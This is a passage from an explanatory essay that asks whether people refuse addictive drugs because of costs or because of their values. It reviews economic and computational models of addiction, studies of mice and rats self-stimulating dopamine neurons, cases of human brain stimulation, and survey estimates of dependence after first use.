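Losing a job or custody of a child can be both a cost of drug use and the loss of something a person values. Stigma starts as a cost, but part of it can become a value. A teenager may avoid drugs because friends would disapprove, and ten years later still avoid them but feel ashamed at the thought of taking them alone. Surveys can easily confuse costs and values. Paternoster and Iovanni re-examined a survey measure of how severe people expected legal punishment to be. They found that it also picked up fear of informal penalties, which had the greatest effects on delinquency.

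Attitudes may also follow behaviour, since people who abstain from a drug for some other reason may come to disapprove of it. In *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization*, non-users differed most from recent users in rejecting drugs generally and in keeping their distance from people who use cannabis. The difference in fear of a police investigation was small and not statistically significant. These results fit the values reading, but the disapproval may have developed after people chose to abstain.

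Laws make values and costs harder to tell apart because people learn from laws as well as fear them. In *Drugs and the Law*, MacCoun (1993) argued that rational deterrence models neglect moral reasoning and informal social control, and counted at least seven ways laws influence drug use. MacCoun and Caulkins (1997) wrote in *Examining the Behavioral Assumptions of the National Drug Control Strategy* that the usual rational-choice view covers only three: fear of punishment, availability and price. The other four are stigma, informal social control, the appeal of forbidden fruit, and the symbolic line a ban draws between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

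In an experimental study, *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) asked 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China about actions subject to legal thresholds, and concluded that laws can change what people regard as socially acceptable. A ban can also affect beliefs about health. Most of the young Swedes in *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults* named prohibition as a prominent reason to abstain and took it as a sign that cannabis is dangerous.

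Legalisation may therefore change costs and values together. Suppose 3 of Carla's 11 units of loss come from a belief that taking drugs is wrong. If legalisation gradually led her to drop that belief, her total would fall from 12 to 9 and she would take the drug, even if her costs stayed at 1. An observer might wrongly conclude that fear of the law had been holding her back.

### Does taking a drug show what someone values?

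In the model, people who take a drug judge it to be worth the costs and the loss. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to doubt this in 1971. He distinguished between wanting something and wanting to have a particular desire, as course notes from Pomona College explain. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand patients, but not want to act on it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

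Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but would rather act on a different desire. A "wanton" addict has no preference about which desire he acts on, and a willing addict is delighted to be addicted. All three take the drug, so the model implies that the reward is larger than the costs and the loss for each of them. That is wrong for the unwilling addict, who still has other values, but they failed to control what he did.

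Holton and Berridge (2014) describe a more extreme case, in which some addicts relapse long after withdrawal is over and intensely want a drug they see as nasty, damaging and worthless. In their view, an addictive desire does not typically enter deliberation as one consideration to weigh against others.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took nearly the opposite view. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat even strong addictions as usually part of a consistent plan, made by someone with stable preferences who looks ahead. Past use builds up a stock, which fades with time:

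change in stock = current use − decay rate × stock

If someone takes 4 doses a month and half the stock fades each month, the stock settles at 8. A bigger stock makes another dose more attractive, but it also brings tolerance and harms health and earnings. The full price of a dose is therefore its market price plus the value of the future harm it causes. A $20 dose that will cause $50 of harm has a full price of $70, although an impatient user will count less of that harm.

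When past use increases the desire for more strongly enough, there is a threshold below which use dwindles to nothing and above which it grows. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend either to abstain from cocaine or to use a lot of it. Two people with identical tastes, wealth and prices can end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one of them divorced or lost a job. Finding many abstainers and a few heavy users in a population is therefore not evidence that the two groups started with different values.

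Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but think they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them using the drug. Their theory does not settle why people refuse drugs, because it counts both going to prison and neglecting a daughter as part of a drug's "full price".

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) presents a rival theory in which drug use by addicts is frequently a mistake. Experience with a drug sensitises people to cues in their surroundings, which then trigger use they would not have chosen. Addicts understand this and try to manage it, for example by avoiding the street where they used to buy heroin.

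Both theories allow for foresight, so evidence of foresight does not decide between them. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that smoking drops after American states pass a cigarette tax but before they impose it. Commitment is a better test. Becker and Murphy's planner might pay for treatment that weakens the habit, but would have no reason to pay just to make a future choice less attractive. People who take disulfiram to make alcohol unpleasant do nearly that, which fits Bernheim and Rangel's theory better.

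Heyman (2017) tried to make Frankfurt's idea testable by proposing that addicts have free will if they want to stop craving drugs and succeed. Heyman's evidence is that the cravings of smokers and heroin addicts vary with whether the drug is available. This shows that cravings are not fixed, but they might fade automatically when the drug is unavailable. A test of Frankfurt's idea would have to show that they faded because the person wanted them to.

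### Which observations would help?

The table shows what we would expect to see if one reading explained most refusals.

| Observation | Values reading | Costs reading |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall while values stay the same | Use rises a little | Use rises a lot |
| People receive a drug without choosing it, and can then get more cheaply | Most stop, to protect what they care about | Most of those who enjoy it continue |
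| A stronger route to reward appears, with the same costs | Most still refuse if it threatens their attachments | Many more accept |
| All costs disappear, but the drug would still change what users care about | Most refuse | Nearly everyone accepts |

It is difficult to lower costs without affecting values. Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* argues that punishment deterred drunk drivers, but that its main long-run effect came through changing what people considered acceptable. A slow change in drug use could come from either prices or norms. Norms usually take years to change, and although a price can change overnight, in Becker and Murphy's theory the effect of a permanent price change on use of an addictive drug also grows over the years, as people's stocks of past use adjust. Studies of how much price and law change drug use therefore need some separate measure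 of what people value.

People who were exposed to an addictive drug without choosing it are useful to study because they never decided to start. If most of them stopped while the drug was still cheap and enjoyable, that would be strong evidence against the costs reading. If most kept taking it, that would be weaker evidence against the values reading, because the drug might have changed the values of people who would have refused it beforehand.

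A stronger reward would not tell the readings apart if it were large enough to outweigh everything. Carla would accept any reward above 12. She would keep refusing as the reward grew only if she expected her loss to grow too, perhaps because a stronger drug would draw her further from her family.

Removing the costs seems the most direct test, but the details of the offer matter. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) discusses "Rhapsodol", an imaginary drug that produces about 30 minutes of vivid imagery and love for all living creatures. It works only once a day, any abrupt movement ends the experience, and it has no lasting effect on the user's mind, body or outlook on life. The example is meant to show whether people object to drugs on principle or because of their consequences. Rhapsodol cannot separate values from costs, because a devoted parent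 and a pure reward-seeker could both take it without losing anything. The harmless drug imagined earlier, whose users come to care about little else, would be a better test.

Polls rarely specify enough to separate values from costs. In YouGov's *Drugs and recreation*, 62% of Americans said that they would not take recreational drugs even without legal or health risks, while 21% said they would. The 62% may have been thinking of their families, their neighbours' opinions, or how little they expected to enjoy drugs. Reason's *Do You Like Coke and Smack?* reports an earlier Zogby poll that removed only the legal risk. In that poll, 99% of respondents said they would not be likely to use drugs such as heroin or cocaine if they were legal. Those answers could simply reflect a fear of overdose, so people's choices when the usual costs are removed are better evidence than either poll.

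### Why volunteers are misleading

People who choose to take a drug differ from those who don't, which creates selection bias. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 100 have few attachments. Sixty of these 100 try a drug, and half of the 60 become addicted. Among the other 900, only 40 try it, and a tenth of them become addicted. So 34 of the 100 people who tried the drug are addicted, or 34%. If all 1,000 had received it and the same rates had applied, 140 would have become addicted, or 14%.

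The bias can also go the other way. Some of the ecstasy non-users thought they were especially prone to addiction. If they were right, a study of users would underestimate the risk to everyone else.

The way researchers find addicts also affects which ones they study. Heyman notes that most addicts do not seek treatment, and that those who do are much more likely to have other disorders, so clinics may give too bleak a picture. General surveys can err in the other direction because, as MacCoun and Martin point out, they miss many of the heaviest users.

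### How many addicts would favour the costs reading?

Suppose researchers could avoid these biases. Ten people receive a very pleasurable drug without choosing it, and can then get more at almost no cost. Before seeing the results, supporters of the values reading predict that each person has a 10% chance of becoming addicted, and supporters of the costs reading predict 60%. These figures are invented, but each side would have to commit to some figure for the result to count as evidence.

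A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is on each reading. Each addicted person multiplies the ratio in favour of the costs reading by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Each person who does not become addicted multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. If four of the ten become addicted, and their outcomes are independent, the ratio is:

6⁴ × (0.4 ÷ 0.9)⁶ ≈ 10

The result is about ten times as probable on the costs reading as on the values reading. With three addicts the ratio is about 0.74, which slightly favours the values reading, and with two the result favours the values reading by about 18 to 1. The two readings are equally supported when about 31% of people are addicted, so the result could favour the costs reading even if most people avoided addiction.

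The answer depends heavily on the predictions. If the drug kept most of its ordinary costs, supporters of the costs reading might predict only 15% addicts. Two addicts in ten would then favour their view by 1.4 to 1, which is very weak evidence. And if Bernheim and Rangel are right that much addictive use is a mistake, supporters of the values reading should raise their prediction, perhaps from 10% to 30%. If supporters of the costs reading still predict 60%, the break-even point moves to about 45%, and four addicts in ten would favour the values reading by nearly 2 to 1.

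## How close do drugs come to direct stimulation of the brain's reward system?

Nobody has made this comparison in people, but neuroscientists have done something similar in mice by letting them press a lever to switch on their own dopamine neurons. About two thirds of these mice kept pressing when the experimenters added electric shocks, compared with about a fifth of the mice that pressed for cocaine. Drugs and direct stimulation act on the same system, but drugs are less selective, and cocaine at least is much less likely to lead to compulsive use.

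### How drugs raise dopamine

The dopamine neurons most relevant here are in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain. Their fibres run to the nucleus accumbens, which helps turn motives into actions, and to the prefrontal cortex. According to *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* (Lüscher and Ungless, 2006), the effect common to all addictive drugs is a rise in dopamine in these areas.

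Drugs raise dopamine in different ways. Normally a neuron releases dopamine into the gap between itself and the next cell, and a transporter protein then pumps it back. Cocaine blocks the transporter, so dopamine builds up in the gap. Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine. Nicotine excites dopamine neurons by activating receptors for another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Heroin and morphine act on opioid receptors, including those on neighbouring cells that usually inhibit the dopamine neurons. When opioids suppress those cells, the dopamine neurons fire more.

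All these routes are indirect, and the drugs also have other effects. Cocaine raises serotonin and noradrenaline as well as dopamine, and the extra serotonin matters a great deal.

Researchers disagree about how much of an opioid's appeal depends on dopamine. Mice that cannot make dopamine still come to prefer a place where they have received morphine. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* (2019) argues that models based entirely on dopamine can hardly explain why rats and people respond so differently to heroin and cocaine. Experiments on dopamine neurons may therefore be a better guide to cocaine than to heroin, although heroin is the standard example in the dispute about AI.

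### Wanting and liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that experiments on rats led them to abandon the common view that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Rats, much like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips as usual when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. When the dopamine system was stimulated, rats pursued food more eagerly but did not appear to enjoy it more.

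Robinson and Berridge call the urge that dopamine produces "wanting", to distinguish it from "liking". People can apparently want a drug in this sense without noticing any effect from it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. In another, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

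The brain's own opioids seem to matter more for liking than dopamine does, according to *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* (2026). Heroin acts directly on opioid receptors and indirectly on dopamine, so it probably increases both liking and wanting. It may therefore be closer to a complete artificial reward than a laser that stimulates only dopamine neurons.

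Dopamine neurons respond mainly to the error in the update rule, which is the reward received minus the old estimate, so dopamine is not the whole reward signal either. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a drinks machine that delivers exactly the can the buyer expected. The buyer has nothing to learn but still enjoys the drink as much as before.

A device that stimulated dopamine neurons might therefore give someone a strong urge to use it again without giving them much pleasure. Even someone who cared only about their own pleasure would have little reason to want it, so refusing it would not show that a person cared about anything else.

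### Why the pleasure fades

In 1974, the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed an influential explanation of tolerance and withdrawal. In their opponent-process theory, a drug first sets off a pleasant response, and the body then produces an unpleasant one to restore the balance. With repeated doses, the pleasant response stays the same, but the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer.

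Suppose the pleasant response to a dose is always 10 units. At first the opposing response is 2 units, so the user feels 8 units better than normal during the dose and 2 units worse afterwards. After months of heavy use, the opposing response is 12 units. The user now feels 2 units worse than normal even on the drug and 12 units worse without it, so the next dose still makes the user feel 10 units better than going without. Someone who cared only about feeling good could therefore have a strong reason to refuse the first dose, but an equally strong reason to take another after months of heavy use.

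George Koob and Michel Le Moal later developed the theory, proposing that repeated use shifts the body's normal state itself downwards. Koob and colleagues linked the unpleasant response to stress chemicals in the brain, especially corticotropin-releasing factor.

Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal, but doubt that this is the main problem in addiction. Cocaine can be very addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms may be modest and short, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. The stress chemical is also an imperfect sign of distress, because rats release it when they eat and will seek stimulation of the cells that release it.

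According to the incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people more reactive to drugs and drug cues. This sensitisation can last for months or years, and it seems to be strongest when users binge and then pause. People may therefore come to want a drug more, even if they like it no more than before or less. The wanting also comes in bursts, depending on the situation. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, but start to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination.

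Opponents of this theory cite brain scans that seem to show a weaker dopamine system in addicted people. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the change, and that scans done without drug cues are poorly suited to detecting a reaction to them. Both sides could be partly right, since a dopamine system can be sluggish in general and still overreact to a drug cue such as a syringe.

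Tolerance does not affect everything a drug does. Morphine makes rats more willing to work for electrical stimulation of the brain, and *Heroin and its metabolites* (2023) reports that this effect did not weaken over several weeks of intermittent treatment. The doses were rising, which could have hidden some tolerance. But if the result is right, the costs reading's claim that heroin's reward soon fades needs to be more precise. The pleasure fades, which would matter to someone who wanted to feel good, but the strengthening effect may not fade much.

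### An error that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 Redish turned the idea that drugs corrupt learning into a mathematical model. With an ordinary reward, the error shrinks as the learner's estimate improves, and learning stops when the error reaches zero. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that cocaine adds some dopamine directly, however well the learner has predicted the drug. If we leave out discounting and any later rewards, the error becomes:

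error = the larger of (reward − old estimate + D) and D

Here D is the extra dopamine. Suppose cocaine brings a reward of 10, D is 2, and the learning rate is one half. The first dose gives an error of 12, so the estimate rises from 0 to 6. The second gives an error of 6, so the estimate rises to 9. The table compares the drug with an ordinary reward of 10.

| Times received | Estimate for the ordinary reward | Estimate for the drug |
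|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.5 |

The estimate for the ordinary reward settles at 10. The estimate for the drug passes 10 and then rises by 1 with every dose, because the error can never fall below 2. (Without that lower limit, it would settle at 12.)

The learner in this model fails as a reward-seeker. After ten doses, it would tend to choose the drug over something worth 15, although the drug still brings a reward of only 10. Redish contrasted the model with Becker and Murphy's theory, in which addicts carry out a consistent plan, and called addiction "inherently irrational". If he was right, heavy drug use may show that a person's value function has become badly wrong, and it does not show that the person values reward above everything else. The model also fits Byrnes's account of why people feel no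 pull towards a drug they have never taken, since the learner's estimate of the drug's value stays at 0 until the first dose.

Some of the model's predictions have been fairly accurate. It predicts that dopamine will surge twice in an experienced user, first in response to the cue and then to the drug itself. Researchers have found both surges in rats, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In Redish's simulations, higher costs reduced drug-taking less than they reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards.

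Other predictions have done badly in tests. Redish expected that animals would not show blocking with drugs. In blocking, an animal that already predicts a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue presented with it. In Redish's theory, a drug always produces a prediction error, so the animal should keep learning about the second cue. But when Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, the animals showed normal blocking with a drug.

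Jaffe and colleagues tried again with 134 rats in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* (2014). The rats received food or nicotine with one cue for ten days, then with that cue and a second one for four more days. The experimenters then measured how readily the rats pressed a lever for the second cue alone. With food, rats made 59% of their presses on that lever if they had already learned the first cue, and 69% if they had not, which is the usual blocking effect. With nicotine, there was no significant difference. According to Redish's 2021 chapter, though, most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, and only the strongest responders to the drug did not.

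Marks and colleagues tested a different prediction in 2010. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, each further dose should still have made the remaining lever more valuable. The rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction, and they seemed to have learned that the lever now delivered less.

The model also mispredicts the effect of punishment. Suppose a shock worth −20 comes with the first dose. The first expression in the formula is then 10 − 20 − 0 + 2 = −8, but the error cannot fall below 2, so the estimate still goes up. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) points out that immediate punishment is therefore ineffective from the start in earlier models. Real animals become insensitive to punishment only after prolonged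 drug use.

Redish never thought the estimates would grow without limit. He also simulated a version in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, and the estimates stayed finite. He later came to see addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, one of which is a runaway estimate. This view fits the experiments better, since only a minority of animals behaved as the original model predicted.

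### Rats with electrodes

Electrical stimulation avoids many of the complications of drugs because nothing has to pass through the blood. After Olds and Milner's discovery, researchers often placed the electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract containing dopamine fibres among many others. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) describes rats that ran uphill and leapt over hurdles to reach a lever that delivered strong stimulation. Others crossed an electrified grid. With continuous access, rats may press for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion. *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) reports that rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

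In one story, macaques would not let go of the device that stimulated their brains. An experimenter had to wait for one monkey to loosen its grip, until a mechanic at the air-force base where they worked used a motor from an aircraft's landing gear to pull the device away. The story is weak evidence because it comes from an unpublished personal account.

Rats that stimulate their brains through electrodes do not seem to get full the way they would with food. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found the same in mice that pressed a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons with a laser. Mice working for food press less as a session goes on, but these mice did not. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice changed how fast they pressed, as if they were aiming for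 a particular rate of stimulation. An animal that wanted as much reward as possible might have pressed as fast as it could all the time.

The urge can also depend on recent experience. Rats work harder for stimulation when they have just received some. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) reported that mice quickly pressed less once pressing no longer switched on the laser. A rat that ignores food while the current is available may therefore behave normally when someone disconnects the wire.

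### Mice that switch on their own dopamine neurons

Electrodes stimulate whatever cells are nearby. Optogenetics is more selective, because researchers use a virus to make one type of neuron sensitive to light, then stimulate it with a laser through an optic fibre. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, did this with dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. For 12 days, each mouse had a daily two-hour session in which it could press one lever to receive a short train of laser pulses, up to 80 times. The mice were soon using all 80 stimulations within an hour.

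The laser appeared to act on the same circuits as cocaine. After an injection of a high dose of cocaine, mice took about 30 stimulations in a 45-minute session, down from about 85, as if the drug had already given them much of the reward they were pressing for. Thirty days after their last session, mice that had used the laser still pressed eagerly for the light that used to signal it, even though the laser was off.

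The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a half-second electric shock to the feet. After four sessions, 23 of 34 mice were still taking nearly as many stimulations as before, 10 had cut back by more than 80%, and one fell in between. Five of 22 mice persisted when the reward was cocaine instead of laser stimulation, and none of 13 did when it was sugar.

The groups are small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than it looks. A standard calculation gives plausible ranges of about 51% to 81% for the laser and 10% to 43% for cocaine. But later experiments at the same university in Geneva produced similar figures. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022), 8 of 35 mice persisted with cocaine. In *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*, Li, Simmler and colleagues (2021) ran both laser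 and cocaine experiments and changed the mice's serotonin.

| Reward | Other conditions | Mice that persisted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | None | 0 of 13 | Pascoli and colleagues |
| Cocaine | None | 5 of 22 (23%) | Pascoli and colleagues |
| Cocaine | None | 8 of 35 (23%) | *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* |
| Cocaine | None | 3 of 26 (12%) | Li and colleagues |
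| Cocaine | Cocaine could not raise serotonin | 14 of 25 (56%) | Li and colleagues |
| Laser | None | 23 of 34 (68%) | Pascoli and colleagues |
| Laser | Salt-water injections | 15 of 25 (60%) | Li and colleagues |
| Laser | A drug that raises serotonin | 4 of 26 (15%) | Li and colleagues |

In the ordinary cocaine groups combined, 16 of 83 mice (19%) persisted, compared with 38 of 59 (64%) in the two ordinary laser groups. Compulsive use was roughly three times as common with direct stimulation of dopamine neurons as with cocaine, but about a third of the stimulated mice still stopped or cut back.

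### Why more mice persist with the laser

The obvious explanation is that the laser is more rewarding than cocaine. Pascoli and colleagues suggested that selective stimulation "may be much more addictive than any drug". The laser also works faster.

The serotonin experiments point to a different explanation. Li and colleagues used mice whose serotonin transporter was altered so that cocaine could not attach to it. These mice learned to take cocaine as quickly as normal mice and worked no harder for it. But once the shocks began, 56% of them persisted, almost the same share as with the laser. Conversely, only 15% of laser mice persisted when given citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin.

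Cocaine raises serotonin levels, which seems to partly protect mice from becoming compulsive users. Serotonin weakens signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating choices, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to control actions. In mice that keep pressing a lever despite shocks, that connection has become stronger. In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, Pascoli and colleagues (2018) artificially strengthened the connection in mice that had stopped pressing, and they began pressing compulsively. Weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

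The difference between cocaine and the laser is therefore poor evidence that more reward leads to more compulsion. Even among mice using the same laser, those that later persisted had worked no harder for it than those that later stopped. Both groups came from a fairly uniform genetic strain, and the researchers think chance changes in the brain during the first weeks of use may help determine which mice persist.

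Some mice may also treat the shock as less of a threat. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, again found that some mice kept using the laser despite shocks and others stopped. They recorded activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps trigger defensive reactions such as freezing and fleeing. It responded less to the shocks in the persistent mice. Suppressing the region made mice that had stopped more persistent, and activating it made persistent mice use the laser less. Pascoli's and Li's groups had found that persistent mice reacted to heat as quickly as the others, so the persistent mice are probably not numb to pain.

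The experiments come close to the test in the previous section, in which people receive a drug without choosing it and then decide whether to continue. On the costs reading, most people who enjoy a drug should continue when it is cheap and reliable, and most of the laser mice did, even with an added cost. But mice that stopped because of a shock were responding to a cost too. Nothing in the experiment required them to give up a companion or a litter of pups, so it could not show whether they would have stopped for the sake of something else. (Given a choice, rats often prefer sugar or company to drugs.)

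A mouse also cannot find out in advance that it has a 64% chance of becoming a compulsive user, but a person could learn their risk, and the two readings imply different reactions. Someone who wanted to keep caring about their family would have a much stronger reason to refuse the laser than to refuse cocaine, while a person who cared only about reward would not mind being unable to stop, as long as the laser kept working and the shocks were mild.

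### The few people with electrodes

In the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the brains of people with schizophrenia. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that the patients felt pleasure when Heath stimulated the septal area, deep in the middle of the brain. The treatment did not help their illness much, and many developed complications such as infections and seizures.

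Heath reported in 1963 that when patients controlled the stimulation themselves, the places they stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking. It also means we cannot infer how good the stimulation felt from how often someone pressed a button.

In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it could also produce erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. Her requests for help show that she valued other things besides the stimulation. In this she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict,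 who takes the drug but would rather act on a different desire.

Doctors have also occasionally caused euphoria while adjusting deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which an implanted electrode delivers a steady current. But a doctor usually controls the current and can turn it down, so we can learn little from these patients' reactions about what people would do with unlimited access.

These cases are very weak evidence. The patients were few and seriously ill, they had agreed to surgery for a medical reason, and their electrodes were in different places. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case in which a patient could not stop than one in which a patient lost interest. The cases show that electrodes can produce pleasure in some people and a compulsive urge in others, but we cannot infer from them how common either result would be among healthy people, or how many would accept an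 electrode.

Far more people have taken medicines that act on dopamine. Doctors prescribe these drugs for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die, and some patients who take them develop compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (2026) reports similar problems in patients taking such drugs for restless legs, fibromyalgia or a type of pituitary tumour. The problems are significantly more common in Parkinson's disease than in restless legs syndrome, so the disease itself probably contributes. But these patients took the drugs to relieve symptoms, not to seek reward, and some still came to want things far more strongly than before.

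## How many people become dependent after trying a drug?

Most people who try cocaine, alcohol, cannabis or heroin do not become dependent on it, though nicotine may be the exception. Among Americans who try cocaine, about a fifth become dependent. About a fifth of the mice that could press a lever for cocaine also kept pressing despite electric shocks, but the match is probably a coincidence, since putting up with shocks is different from meeting the criteria for a diagnosis.

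Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, estimated the figure for cocaine from NESARC, a national survey of American adults' drinking, drug use and mental health. Interviewers questioned 43,093 people in 2001–02 and interviewed 34,653 of them again about three years later. The people interviewed both times included 15,918 users of nicotine, 28,907 of alcohol, 7,389 of cannabis and 2,259 of cocaine. People counted as dependent if, within a one-year period, they had at least three of seven signs, such as tolerance, withdrawal and failed attempts to stop. The table shows the lifetime estimates beside the ten-year estimates, which Drug Policy Facts quotes from the same paper.

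| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life | Time by which half the cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

### Why the lifetime figures are so much higher

Ten years after first use, nicotine and cocaine look about equally addictive, but over a lifetime nicotine makes three times as large a share of its users dependent. The difference is one of timing. This kind of analysis estimates, for each year after first use, the risk that a user who is not yet dependent will become so. It then combines the yearly risks:

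share dependent after n years = 1 − (1 − risk in year 1) × … × (1 − risk in year n)

A constant risk of 1.7% a year adds up to about 16% after ten years and 64% after sixty, which is close to the pattern for nicotine. With cocaine, about 70% of those who ever become dependent do so within ten years. Most people who try cocaine probably give it up fairly soon, while many smokers continue to smoke and run the risk for decades.

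The lifetime figures are also less certain. A 25-year-old who began smoking at 18 provides only seven years of data, so the estimates for later decades depend on older people, who started smoking when it was more common. The 67.5% is therefore a projection for smokers who live through all those decades at the risks the survey found.

An earlier study, *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994), used a simpler calculation, based on interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. Among people who had ever used each drug, the estimated share who had ever been dependent on it was 31.9% for tobacco, 23.1% for heroin, 16.7% for cocaine, 15.4% for alcohol, 9.1% for cannabis and 4.9% for psychedelics such as LSD.

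The tobacco figure is less than half of NESARC's 67.5%, partly because many young smokers in the sample still had time to become dependent. The two studies also seem to have counted different people as users. Anthony and his co-authors estimated that 76% of Americans had smoked at least once, but only 46% of the people NESARC interviewed twice were counted as nicotine users. NESARC probably left out many people who had only tried a cigarette or two. If so, the share of all people who have ever smoked who become dependent is lower than 67.5%, and could be below half.

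### Heroin

The dispute about reward is mostly about heroin, and there is little evidence on it. Only 1.5% of the population in the 1994 study had tried heroin, or about 120 people in a sample of that size, so the true share of users who became dependent could plausibly be from 12% to 34%.

*Changes in US Lifetime Heroin Use and Heroin Use Disorder Prevalence* (Martins, Sarvet and colleagues, 2017) makes similar estimates from NESARC and a new round of it in 2012–13. *Risk of heroin dependence in newly incident heroin users* (Santiago Rivera, Havens and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the government's household survey, which included more than 1,000 people who had first taken heroin within the previous 12 months. Volkow and colleagues (2021), quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Development of Substance Use Disorders By Adolescents Estimated Using NSDUH Data*, looked at young adults in the same survey.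 *New Findings on Substance Use and Dependence Following Initiation* gives a lower official estimate.

| People counted | Outcome | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who had used heroin, 1990–92 | Dependence at any time | 23% | Anthony and colleagues |
| Anyone who had used heroin, 2001–02 | Dependence at any time | 28% | Martins and colleagues |
| Anyone who had used heroin, 2012–13 | Dependence at any time | 25% | Martins and colleagues |
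| People who started in the past year, 2002–16 | Dependence | 23–38% | Santiago Rivera and colleagues |
| Young adults who started in the past year | Heroin use disorder | 31% | Volkow and colleagues, in Drug Policy Facts |
| People who started 13–24 months earlier | Dependence in the past year | 13% | *New Findings on Substance Use and Dependence Following Initiation* |

The lifetime shares are not clearly higher than the first-year share, even though some people presumably become dependent after their first year. Michigan State University's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018) suggests this is because surveys of lifetime use miss users who have died or gone to prison, and because people remember the past year better than the distant past. The first-year share also varied widely, reaching nearly 50 to 60% in some recent years. Heroin may have become cheaper or easier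 to get, but with only about 70 new users a year in the sample, some of the variation must be chance.

The 13% estimate may miss people who became dependent within weeks and soon stopped. Together, the figures suggest that about a quarter to a third of people who try heroin become dependent, with a wide margin of error.

The answer also depends on the diagnosis. Martins and her co-authors counted heroin "abuse" as well as dependence. The criteria for abuse include using the drug in dangerous situations or despite repeated trouble with other people. In the 2001–02 survey, 63% of people who had ever used heroin had met this broader definition of a disorder at some point, compared with 43% in the 2012–13 survey.

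No comparable estimate exists for street fentanyl, which many American users now get instead of heroin. According to Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact*, the government survey asks about street fentanyl only after the questions on disorders, so its counts of disorders exclude street fentanyl.

### What surveys of users miss

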